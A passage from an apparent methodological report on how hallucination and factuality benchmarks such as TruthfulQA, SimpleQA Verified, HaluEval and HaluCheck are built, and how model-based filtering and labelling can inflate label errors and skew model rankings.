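Even the unfiltered questions aren't a neutral sample, since Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning what misled GPT-3. A TruthfulQA score measures how readily a model repeats popular misconceptions. To check whether odd phrasing caused the wrong answers, they changed one to three words in each of a set of questions. GPT-3 wrongly said fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on the altered questions, so phrasing can't explain most of the failures. A model can score high without knowing the answers, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

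Many researchers use a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has been corrected twice. In the original version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could rule them out without knowing the answer. Its creators replaced it in 2025 with a choice between one true and one false answer. Their announcement, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably performed close to human level and that the most capable models now often score highest.

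Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then showed that a simple classifier could label 68.9% of the answers in the new version correctly without seeing the questions, mainly by counting negations. They removed pairs until this signal had almost disappeared, leaving 476 of the 790. According to the project's web page, the ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Both corrections make the multiple-choice version more reliable, but its false answers come from the test's makers, so it no longer tests the errors models make on their own.

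### SimpleQA and its corrected version

For SimpleQA, trainers employed by OpenAI wrote factual questions with a single short answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). They could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models answered it wrongly. All four were versions of GPT-4 until near the end of the work, when Wei and colleagues replaced one with GPT-3.5 so that slightly easier questions would pass. A second trainer then answered every question independently, and a question stayed only if the two trainers' answers matched. Wei and colleagues estimate from a further check of 1,000 questions that about 3% still have faults.

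The rule that at least one of the four models must answer a question wrongly is fairly lenient. If each model had an independent 80% chance of answering correctly, the question would pass 59% of the time. Yet GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of the finished set correctly, so the difficulty probably comes more from the obscurity of the questions than from the filter. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used in the filtering, are consistent with this. It answered 28.9% correctly and declined to answer 35.0%. Of the questions it attempted, it got 44.5% right, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o.

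In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, since the original included, for example, 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They also dropped questions whose sources conflicted, and removed 809 because the websites with the answers restrict AI companies' use of their content. When choosing which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly.

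Haas and colleagues' records show how much a filter can change a score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% after they resolved conflicts between sources and allowed a margin of error in numerical answers. They then discarded 73 questions that all three filter models had answered correctly, to leave models more room to improve, and the score fell to 55.6%. That is almost exactly what would happen if Gemini 2.5 Pro had also answered all 73 correctly. Its final score is close to its 55.1% on the original test because the filtering offset most of the gain from the earlier corrections.

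That score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so a model that hallucinates more can still score higher. GPT-5 scored 52.3% and Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3%. But GPT-5 answered 43.7% of the questions wrongly, while Claude Opus 4 answered about 16% wrongly and declined to answer most of the rest.

Scores have risen since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the test independently, explains on its *SimpleQA Verified* page why it changed its method. When models were given the questions without an instruction to guess, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has therefore told models to guess when unsure, and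 it has retired its older scores. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores compare models' recall of obscure facts more fairly, but a model no longer benefits from declining to answer when unsure.

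## Checking that the false answers are false

A second trainer's answers helped confirm that SimpleQA's gold answers were right. When a chatbot writes wrong answers for a test set, the test set needs evidence that each one is false. HaluEval's generated texts had no such check, and Chen and colleagues list HaluEval among the benchmarks without human-verified test labels.

The check matters most for the hard answers that designers most want to keep, because a filter that favours closeness to the truth will eventually select answers that are true. For the question about Zilpo Road, such a filter would favour "The Midland Trail" over "Lake Michigan" or "Interstate 64", but the Midland Trail is another name for U.S. Highway 60, the correct answer.

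False answers that are close in meaning to the right answer are more of a problem than those that are close in wording. "U.S. Highway 70" differs from the right answer by one digit but is still wrong. Questions with one short answer allow many such near misses. Questions about how a drug works allow fewer, because an explanation that leaves out a detail is often still true.

Labels for short facts can be very accurate. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two annotators checked 500 answers that were labeled false but that language models had given with high confidence, such as that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. The annotators could see each correct answer and all its known aliases, and they confirmed that 493 of the answers were false.

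### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the candidate answers are in fact correct. A difficulty filter keeps a share $k_T$ of these and a share $k_F$ of the false ones. The label contamination of the finished set, meaning the share of its "false" answers that are correct, is then

$$c = \frac{\epsilon\,k_T}{\epsilon\,k_T + (1-\epsilon)\,k_F}.$$

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers that are meant to be false, but 50 of them (5%) are correct. The filter keeps only the answers that a detector accepts as true. If the detector accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the false ones, 45 correct answers and 190 false ones remain. Correct answers now make up 19% of the set, almost four times their original share.

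As with HaluEval's judge, a better detector makes this worse, because fewer false answers get past it while the correct ones still do. The table is based on the assumption that the filter always keeps 90% of the correct answers.

| False answers kept | Contamination if 1% of candidates are correct | If 5% are correct | If 10% are correct | Perfect detector's accuracy (5% case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
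| 90% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 95.7% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 19.1% | 33.3% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 50.0% | 83.9% |
| 5% | 15.4% | 48.6% | 66.7% | 75.7% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that never makes a mistake, on a test that is half gold answers and half "false" ones. This detector loses a mark whenever it accepts a correct answer that is labelled false, so its accuracy is $1 - c/2$. Another detector can beat that score only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. A classifier trained on the dataset could easily do this by learning the generator's style and flagging everything the generator wrote, true or false. The 96.7% that Chundru and Biswas's classifier scored on HaluEval's question-answering items is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct.

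Designers seldom know $\epsilon$ or the two separate rates, but they know $K$, the overall share of candidates that the filter kept. At worst, the filter keeps every correct answer, so $c$ is at most $\epsilon/K$. HaluEval's judge kept one candidate out of two, so it could at most double the contamination. A filter that keeps one candidate in ten could multiply it by ten.

### What a checking model throws away

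Another model can check that each answer is false, but if it relies on its own knowledge, it removes the false answers it fails to recognise as false along with the correct ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 false answers are easy and 400 are hard, and the checking model recognises 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. It keeps 570 easy answers and 160 hard ones, so the share of hard answers drops from 40% to 22%.

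A difficulty filter keeps answers that a model labels as true, while a correctness filter keeps answers that a model labels as false. If the same model applied both filters with the same information and was consistent, no answer would pass both.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, faced this problem when preparing data to train a detector. They took documents and labelled claims from existing datasets and asked DeepSeek-V3.2-Think to judge each claim and explain its verdict. They discarded every example where the verdict differed from the label, because the explanation would have been for a wrong verdict. But they warn that filtering for correct labels can leave too many easy examples.

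Their remedy is a filter for diversity. They group similar examples, take the most central one from each group as a probe, and test whether showing a model a new example makes the model more confident of the right answers to the probes. They keep the example if it helps with at least half of the probes. This favours examples that are useful for many kinds of error, but it can't restore the hard ones that the first filter discarded. Losing those may leave a detector trained on the data weaker on difficult cases, and would make every detector look better than it is if the data were used as a test set.

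### Giving the checker more information

The two aims conflict much less if the checking model has information that the filter model and the test model lack. "U.S. Highway 70" can then pass both filters, because it fools a model working from memory but the passage shows it is false.

In the example with 235 surviving answers, suppose a checker that can see the passage removes 95% of the correct answers and none of the false ones. Contamination falls from 19% to about 1%, and the test stays just as hard.

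If the test model also gets the passage, the checker needs another advantage, such as the gold answer, a record of what the generator changed, or time to search for evidence.

Checking against a reference answer works best when a question has only one right answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compares a person's factual-correctness labels for 900 model-written answers with labels from seven models that could see the reference answers. Under a prompt that treated unsupported content as hallucination, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the roughly 500 correct answers, many of them because they included true details that the short reference answer didn't contain.

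A second prompt distinguished between information missing from the reference and information that contradicts it. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged only 76 correct answers but missed 47 hallucinations, up from 4. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 correct answers under the first prompt and 54 under the second, so models can respond quite differently to the same instruction.

A checker for manufactured errors that behaved like GPT-5.4 under the first prompt would accept as false almost any answer that differed from the gold one. It would mark "people use a knife to cut paper" as false just because the gold answer is scissors. MedHallu's check for paraphrases has a related weakness.

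A source text doesn't guarantee good verdicts either. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier compared claims in models' answers with medical guidelines, and an audit checked all 606 of its rejections. The claim contradicted the guidelines in 284 cases, so fewer than half of the rejections were right. The claim agreed with the guidelines in 235 cases and was correct according to some other source in another 50.

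The danger is probably smaller for deliberately generated errors than that result suggests. When most claims are true, as they may have been in those answers, even a modest rate of false alarms produces many wrong rejections. When a generator has tried to make every candidate false, most rejections will be right even if the verifier is poor. But the check is meant to catch the few candidates that are correct, and a verifier that often rejects true claims will let many of them into the dataset as false answers.

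### HAD: a generator checks its own work

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check the errors it had written for HAD against general and task-specific criteria. These were meant to catch cases where it had not followed the instructions, got the type of error wrong or marked the wrong words as false. The check passed 82.3% of the items, leaving 90,088.

These two figures are inconsistent if the pass rate applies to single candidates. Five candidates per item, with 10,000 source items for each of 11 error types, would make 550,000 candidates, and 82.3% of those is about 453,000. But 82.3% of the 110,000 source items is about 90,500, very close to the number kept. The rate may therefore be the share of items with at least one usable candidate. In that case, the share of single candidates that passed could be far lower, about 29% if the five candidates were independent.

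To build a test set, the researchers drew 20 items for each combination of task and error type, 1,240 in all, and two of them judged each item. Only 66.4% of the items passed. The two judges agreed on 80.6% of them. If an item passed only when both accepted it, then both rejected about 14% and they disagreed on about 19%.

Some of the failed items did contain a real error, but of the wrong type, so the share of wrong "hallucinated" labels was probably well below 34%. The researchers edited many of the failed items to fix them and ended up with 1,124 false texts. Still, GPT-4o had approved all 1,240, so its approval was clearly not a good substitute for reading them.

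### MedHal: a checker with the answer in view

*MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from MedHallu and *MedHalu*, is a much larger medical dataset, with 828,974 statements. A chatbot didn't have to invent most of the false ones. Some came from wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which Llama 3.3 70B turned into full sentences, and others from swapping details of the same kind between patients' records. For summaries of medical papers, though, the model changed one sentence so that it contradicted the source.

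Llama 3.3 70B then judged each statement, and the researchers kept only those where its verdict matched the intended label. They gave it the correct answer for the multiple-choice questions and the original sentence for the summaries. For the multiple-choice questions only, they also removed statements containing words such as "question" or "answer", because the model that wrote the statements sometimes restated its task instead of making a medical claim.

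Two of the researchers, both doctoral students in medical fields, later checked 100 statements from each task, half labelled true and half labelled false.

| Source of the statements | Kept after filtering | Labels valid, first annotator | Labels valid, second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple-choice questions (two datasets) | 90.8% and 93.2% | 78% | 90% |
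| Patients' records | 82.0% | 86% | 98% |
| MedNLI, used unchanged | 100% | 81% | 97% |

The summaries came out best, probably because the checker could compare the altered sentence with the original. The patients' records lost the most statements. Lamarche and colleagues point out that this source dataset was synthetic, but swapping may also have contributed, because exchanging the prescriptions of two patients who take the same drug produces a true statement.

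The first annotator also rejected 19% of the labels from MedNLI, an existing dataset whose statements Lamarche and colleagues hadn't altered, so faulty generation can't explain all of that annotator's objections. Most of the labels that either annotator rejected were not specific enough to be clearly right. A statement might be true at one stage of a patient's illness and false at another, or true in a narrow setting but false as a general claim. A better checking model wouldn't solve this, because the statement itself is unclear.

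### HaluCheck: agreement among three models

Qiu and colleagues used agreement among models to check HaluCheck, which contains 42,980 pairs of true and false material. About 27,000 pairs are texts about real subjects, and 1,000 involve invented ones. The other 15,000 are records of agents, chatbots that plan steps and use software tools. In these, the error might be a misread search result or a wrong tool setting.

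A program first confirms that each altered passage matches its original. Then the three generators score each item for qualities such as validity, coherence and naturalness, and all of them must approve it.

If each model independently overlooked 20% of the faulty items, only 0.8% of these items would get past all three. In practice, models often overlook the same faults, and one of the three models checking an item is always the one that wrote it. Requiring all three to approve an item also removes good items. If each model independently rejected 10% of the good items, 27% would be lost. The paper doesn't give the share of items that failed, so it is hard to say how strict the check was.

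Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the false texts read naturally by measuring their perplexity under the model Qwen3-8B. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. Average perplexity was almost the same for false and true Chinese texts (16.74 and 16.67), but about 10% higher for false English texts than for true ones (12.14 and 11.05). This test measures style, so it doesn't show whether the labels are right.

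People then inspected 100 items from each of four subsets:

| Subset | Valid items | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese texts | 100% | 97.7% |
| English texts | 100% | 98.2% |
| Chinese agent records | 99% | 84.1% |
| English agent records | 95% | 92.2% |

A text with several changes may still be false when one of them is faulty. A faulty change matters more when the model must also locate each error, as in HaluCheck.

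The text labels look very good, but finding no invalid items among 200 is compatible with a true invalid rate of up to about 1.5%. The inspectors also knew which changes they were meant to confirm. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the errors from scratch would have been much harder, but knowing the intended error may also make an inspector too ready to agree with the label.

With labels of this quality, low scores on the texts mostly reflect errors by the models rather than errors in the labels. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models and gave half a mark for the answer "uncertain". On texts about real subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 84.4% in Chinese and 84.9% in English. GPT-5.4 scored 63.1% and 71.3%, and most others scored between 50% and 70%. The best scores on agent records were 64.6% in Chinese and 72.4% in English.

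The half marks affect these results more than the wrong labels do. GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" for 55.6% of the English texts and scored 65.3% overall. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about 84% of the time.

### Audits by people

The most thorough check is to have people read everything. *PerHalluEval* (2025) describes a Persian benchmark in which three annotators judged each of 4,000 generated answers and 4,000 generated summaries. An item stayed if at least two annotators called it hallucinated. This removed 171 answers (4.3%) and 83 summaries (2.1%). The check took 24,000 judgements, and checking HaluEval's generated texts the same way would take 90,000.

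Most designers check less, or give the annotators less to work with. For *MedHalu*, 30 people with degrees in health or medicine judged 500 question-answer pairs, with three people for each pair. They had two hours for every 50 pairs, or under two and a half minutes per pair, which leaves little time to look anything up. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers of each language compared edited sentences with the originals and rejected edits that contained no hallucination. They received no other information, so they could see that the meaning had changed but often couldn't know whether the new version was false.

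Both papers report good agreement between annotators, at 0.83 for *MedHalu* and between 0.72 and 0.81 for *HalluVerse25*, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But annotators who agree may be making the same mistake. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters labelled chatbots' replies to factual questions. Replies that only asked for missing information, such as which team the user meant, should have been labelled as abstentions, but both raters marked many of them as incorrect. The researchers later reviewed 468 replies that contained a refusal or a request for clarification, and had to relabel 247.

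No published audit of HaluEval's generated answers seems to give both a sample size and an error rate. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compares detectors on four datasets from the HaluBench collection and leaves out the rest because of "prevalent annotation errors". The omitted datasets appear to be HaluEval and RAGTruth, but the paper gives no examples or counts of the errors, so this is weak evidence about either dataset.

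*HalluSAE* (2026) hints at how often HaluEval's questions lead to arguable answers. The paper used these questions but apparently had Gemma 2 9B write new answers, which GPT-4o and then human experts labelled. It removed 76 of 1,876 answers (4%) as ambiguous. Of these, 23 lacked a unit, such as "330" without "metres", 19 had the wrong level of detail, such as "China" for "Beijing", and 18 were partly correct. GPT-4o and the experts disagreed on the other 16.

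The share of arguable answers could well be higher among HaluEval's own false answers, since about half of them reportedly follow the specificity pattern, whereas nobody had asked Gemma for a near miss. Checking 400 randomly chosen false answers would take fairly little work and would give the rate to within about three percentage points if it were near 10%.

An audit should also include the answers labelled correct, because people miss errors in those too. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) presents revised labels for RAGTruth, the collection of natural errors. The revised labels differ from the originals in 1,546 cases, including 676 where the original annotators had found no hallucination. In one error they missed, the source described 100 people falling ill (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and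 5 crew".

A model can help people find such errors. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators revised 1,650 examples from DeFacto, an existing dataset with human explanations of factual errors. They then reviewed additional errors suggested by a language model, which raised the total number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131. The researchers removed 181 examples in which the annotators couldn't decide whether a suggestion was an error. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

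## How filtering changes scores and rankings

Filtering can change which model ranks first, even if every answer labelled false really is false. It lowers scores most for the model used as the filter and for models that make the same mistakes, so a weaker model that makes different mistakes can come out ahead.

### How the weakest model can come first

Suppose models A and B each get 80% of 1,000 test items right, and model C gets 70%. A designer who wants a harder test uses A as the filter model and keeps only the 200 items that A got wrong. A and B have similar gaps in their knowledge, so B also got 120 of these wrong and scores 40% on the filtered test. C's errors are unrelated to A's, so C still scores 70%.

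| Model | Correct on all 1,000 items | Correct on the 200 kept items |
|---|---|---|
| A (filter model) | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 70% |

The weakest model now leads by 30 points. The 200 items are the ones that A, and models like A, get wrong. They aren't harder for every model, since C scores as well on them as on the rest.

More generally, let $e_f$ be the filter model's error rate, $e_m$ the error rate of another model, and $\varphi$ the correlation between their errors. The other model's error rate on the kept items is

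$$e_m + \varphi\sqrt{\frac{e_m(1-e_m)(1-e_f)}{e_f}}.$$

In the example, $\varphi$ is 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The formula implies that a given correlation lowers a model's score more when the filter model is more accurate. If B's errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the filter model's, B would score 56% after filtering with a model that gets 20% of items wrong, but 28% with one that gets 5% wrong.

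In a hallucination test, the filter usually selects only the false answers. If the table described false answers, and models A, B and C correctly accepted 80%, 80% and 70% of an equal number of gold answers, their overall scores would be 40%, 60% and 70%, so C would still lead. Random guessing would catch half of the filtered false answers, more than B catches, because its errors don't depend on A's.

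Real models' errors are also partly random. Suppose A always gets 700 items right and 100 wrong, and guesses on the other 200 with an even chance of being right. Its 200 errors then include about 100 unlucky guesses. If A takes the filtered test again, it will get about half of those 100 right and score 25% instead of 0%, although the model hasn't changed. A researcher who tried a new prompt on the second run might wrongly credit the prompt with the improvement.

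Changing how the test presents its items can have a similar effect. MedHallu's three filter models chose between a true and a false answer during filtering, but the finished test showed them one answer at a time. In that format, they correctly identified as false some of the "hard" answers that all three had misjudged during filtering.

### Tests of the effect with real models

The most thorough study of this problem, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), compares 18 filter models. It uses AFLite, which removes items whose answers simple classifiers can easily predict, to filter SNLI, a similar dataset called MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

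The researchers changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from the training data and then removed the easy items from a separate evaluation set. This produced 18 filtered versions of each evaluation set, one for each filter model. They tested all 18 models on every version and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger filter models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering by the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Random guessing would score about 33%. The 18 models scored within about ten points of each other, with an average gap of about 0.6 points between neighbours in the ranking, so different answers on a few items could change the order.

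The rankings changed from one filter model to the next, most on MNLI and SNLI. On the two common-sense tests, most models stayed well above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher, but the exact order also varied. As the filter models became stronger, the weakest models scored slightly better on three of the datasets, much as C benefits from making different errors from A.

Phang and colleagues also tested models that shared a base model (the general-purpose model before training on the task) with the filter model. Nearly every test model fell several places in the ranking, except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. None rose. They had trained the filter and test models separately, so leaving only the exact filter model out of a ranking doesn't keep closely related models from falling.

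The filtered sets also contained more items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI evaluation item, and the datasets' makers had kept items on which at least three agreed. Agreement was lower among items that remained after filtering by stronger models, and consistently high among items that AFLite removed in its first round. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. This is another reason to suspect that filtering a hallucination test can concentrate wrong labels.

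They found similar signs in ANLI, for which people wrote items to fool a particular model. That model was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds of writing, and it scored well below chance on the items from those rounds. Most other models scored close to chance, and the largest DeBERTa models did better.

Phang and colleagues also read their results more favourably. The filtered tests were harder for nearly all models, as intended. When most of the remaining items are too hard, models have to guess, so some instability in the rankings is expected. Disputed items can also be useful if researchers score models on how well they predict the spread of people's answers, instead of treating the majority answer as the only correct one.

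This explains much of the instability, but not the penalty for sharing a base model with the filter. Random reordering would have moved some of the lower-ranked models up, but none rose.

Most of these models read text without generating it, had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and needed separate training for each dataset. Today's chatbots are far larger and answer from a prompt, so the effects may differ in size for them. But the selection effect follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model.

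Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, deliberately left one model out of their filter. Their test measures social bias. A model reads a factual sentence and then a generalisation about a group, and should answer that the fact neither supports nor contradicts the generalisation. BERT suggested new wordings for an existing test, and an item could stay only if at least one of three filter models got it wrong. The researchers then removed unsuitable items by hand. The paper's bias scores imply the following accuracies:

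| Model | Role | Original test | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | filter model | 97.4% | 67.3% |
| BART | filter model | 96.4% | 60.2% |
| ALBERT | left out of the filter | 95.7% | 68.9% |
| ELECTRA | filter model | 91.8% | 33.7% |

ALBERT rose from third place to first. The change was small, since less than two points separated it from RoBERTa on either test, but it fits the selection effect. ALBERT also lost nearly 27 points, so the new items were hard even for a model that was not used to select them.

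The filter model's disadvantage can be much smaller if it does a different task during filtering than during testing. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer when shown only the four options. On the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

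Filtering tended to lower scores more for models that chose the same options as Haiku when the question was hidden. Across 12 models, the correlation between agreement with Haiku and the drop in score was 0.892. It fell to 0.577 without Llama 3.1 8B, which picked option A for 92% of the questions, so its choices hardly depended on what the options said.

When the models could see the questions, Haiku ranked fourth of 13 on a sample of the removed questions and fifth on a sample of those kept. Filtering therefore put it at little disadvantage in the normal exam, probably because the filter had not used its answers to the full questions. Filtering is more likely to disadvantage the model used as the filter in HaluEval and MedHallu, because their filters have a model judge which answer is more plausible or accurate, which is close to the task in the finished test.

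### How often models make the same mistakes

How much a filter distorts a ranking depends on how much the models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured one kind of overlap on two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

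The overlap was greater between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. It was also greater between more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities. This matters because designers tend to use accurate models as filters, and readers tend to care most about comparisons between accurate models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even higher agreement, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

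These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both fail. They don't show how often the models fail on the same question, which determined B's score in the example. They still matter for hallucination tests because if one model picks a false answer, others are likely to pick it too. This helps explain why filtered tests are often hard for models that weren't used in the filtering.

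*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a measure that covers both kinds of overlap and allows for random errors. The researchers drew five answers from each model to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The measure is the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one model is wrong. If one model gives a certain wrong answer four times out of five, another gives it three times, and both are otherwise right, the result is 12 out of 23, or 52%. With only one answer from each model, the result for the same question could have been 100% or 0%.

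Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But shared caution can inflate such correlations. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would make identical errors without sharing any false belief.

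If all the strong models share a filter model's errors to a similar degree, filtering will lower their scores by similar amounts and may barely change their order. Models with unusual errors, which can include weak ones, gain the most relative to the others.

### Does a test favour the model that wrote it?

A model that writes a test may have an advantage on it, unlike a model that filters one. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write both the questions and the answer keys for benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio on the model's own benchmark with the ratio on a benchmark by human experts. The ratios were higher on the models' own benchmarks, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

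Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of this advantage in mathematics, and 80% in language understanding, to wrong labels. A model that records a wrong answer to its own question may give the same answer when tested, and the scoring then counts it as correct. Familiar topics and phrasing explain the rest.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used a model's answers on HELM as the answer key. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, particularly those from the same company as the one that supplied the key, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

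The same thing could happen in a hallucination test. If a generator misclassifies a true statement as false, it may use that statement as its false answer. When it later takes the test, it may flag the statement and be marked correct, while a model that correctly classifies the statement as true is marked wrong. This is less likely in HaluEval than in benchmarks that models write entirely, because HaluEval's questions and gold answers came from older datasets.

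A model has a further advantage if it also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo, translate each other's texts into English, and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. The bias was smaller for all three when a separate program did the grading.

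The models write less well in these languages and tend to repeat themselves, so each model's texts have a recognisable style. In another experiment with chatbot prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about a fifth of a place higher than the other two models ranked it. HaluEval is in English and has fixed labels, so this kind of bias is probably a minor problem there.

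### Does HaluEval penalise ChatGPT?

ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, selected the more plausible ones, and was then tested on them. Writing the answers may have raised its score, but selecting the more plausible ones probably lowered it. Li and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2, which had no part in building the dataset.

| Test model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
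|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.59% | 72.40% | 58.53% |
| Claude 2 | 69.78% | 64.73% | 57.75% |
| Claude | 67.60% | 64.83% | 53.76% |

Claude 2 beat ChatGPT by about seven points in question answering but lost by nearly eight in dialogue. The small difference on summaries could be due to chance. ChatGPT's clear lead in dialogue suggests that choosing the false texts did not put it at a large disadvantage on every task.

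Most of ChatGPT's mistakes in dialogue had nothing to do with the filter, since they were apparently true replies that it flagged as false. In question answering, it mostly missed false answers. The filter may have lowered its score there, or ChatGPT may have tended not to flag answers, true or false. We can't tell which without the same breakdown for Claude 2.

Choosing between two candidates probably can't explain the whole seven-point gap, since under moderate assumptions it lowers a typical detector's score by only about four points. Claude 2's score would fall somewhat too, because models share many errors, so ChatGPT's extra loss from having been the judge would be less than four points.

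ChatGPT can miss its own errors on other tests. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in HaluEval, detected only 21.9% of its own hallucinations when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. So ChatGPT's low detection rate in HaluEval's question-answering task isn't by itself evidence of a penalty.

Testing both models on the answers that ChatGPT rejected would show how much more the filtering lowers ChatGPT's score than Claude 2's. For example, if ChatGPT caught 50% of the rejected answers and 38% of the chosen ones, while Claude 2 caught 60% and 55%, the filtering would have lowered ChatGPT's score by seven points more. Without such a comparison, the evidence on whether HaluEval is unfair to ChatGPT remains mixed.

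### Making rankings fairer

A designer can filter with several models. If the designer in the earlier example used both A and B and kept every item that either got wrong, 280 items would remain. A and B would each score 29%, so they would be tied again, as they should be, but C would still lead with 70%. Filtering with several models can therefore make the comparison among those models fairer while leaving their comparison with other models unfair.

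Filtering may also lower some filter models' scores more than others. In the social bias test, an item was kept if any of the three filter models got it wrong. ELECTRA had made the most mistakes on the original test, so it probably accounted for more of the new items than the other models did, and its score fell the most.

A stricter rule limits the influence of any one model. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, tried 2,200 questions on four models from different companies and sent a question to human review if at most two of them answered correctly. That left 1,013 questions, on which the four models averaged about 36%. Their average is low partly because the questions were selected using their wrong answers, so a new model could score higher without being better.

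*APEX-Accounting* (2026) instead selects whole groups of related tasks by the average score of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaging over many tasks makes one model's unlucky answer less likely to decide which groups stay. But many readers would want to see these same models in the ranking.

Yuan and colleagues found that pooling benchmarks written by different models also reduces the advantage a model has on a test it wrote. After they corrected some of the bias in individual questions, the average advantage was 0.031 when they pooled benchmarks from three models and 0.008 with seven. Phang and colleagues suggest using panels of models for filtering too, but warn that these would cost more and would still select too many disputed items.

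Leaving the filter models out of the ranking deals with the most obvious unfairness. Qiu and colleagues did this for HaluCheck by testing 14 models, none of which was among the three that wrote and checked its errors. But both groups include models from the Qwen and Llama families, and Phang and colleagues' results suggest that filtering can also disadvantage models related to the filter models. The risk is smaller in HaluCheck because the three models scored each item's quality, and an item didn't have to fool them to be kept.

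If the filter models are the best available, excluding them from the ranking leaves out the models that matter most. Using older models as filters avoids this, but the remaining items may be easy for a newer model. Excluding the filter models also doesn't help an unrelated model that happens to make the same mistakes.

A filter can also favour the models used in it if it keeps the items they handle well. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps harmful questions that models from at least two of five families refused to answer. Refusal is the desired response, so the filter's models might have an advantage. The researchers compared these models with three from outside the filter and attributed the difference to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. That may be right, but comparing different models can't fully separate their ability from the effect of the filter.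 Comparing each model's scores on filtered and unfiltered questions would be more informative.

Publishing unfiltered scores is the most useful of these remedies, and it need not cost much. A designer can test every model on a random sample of the removed items and calculate its score on the original collection:

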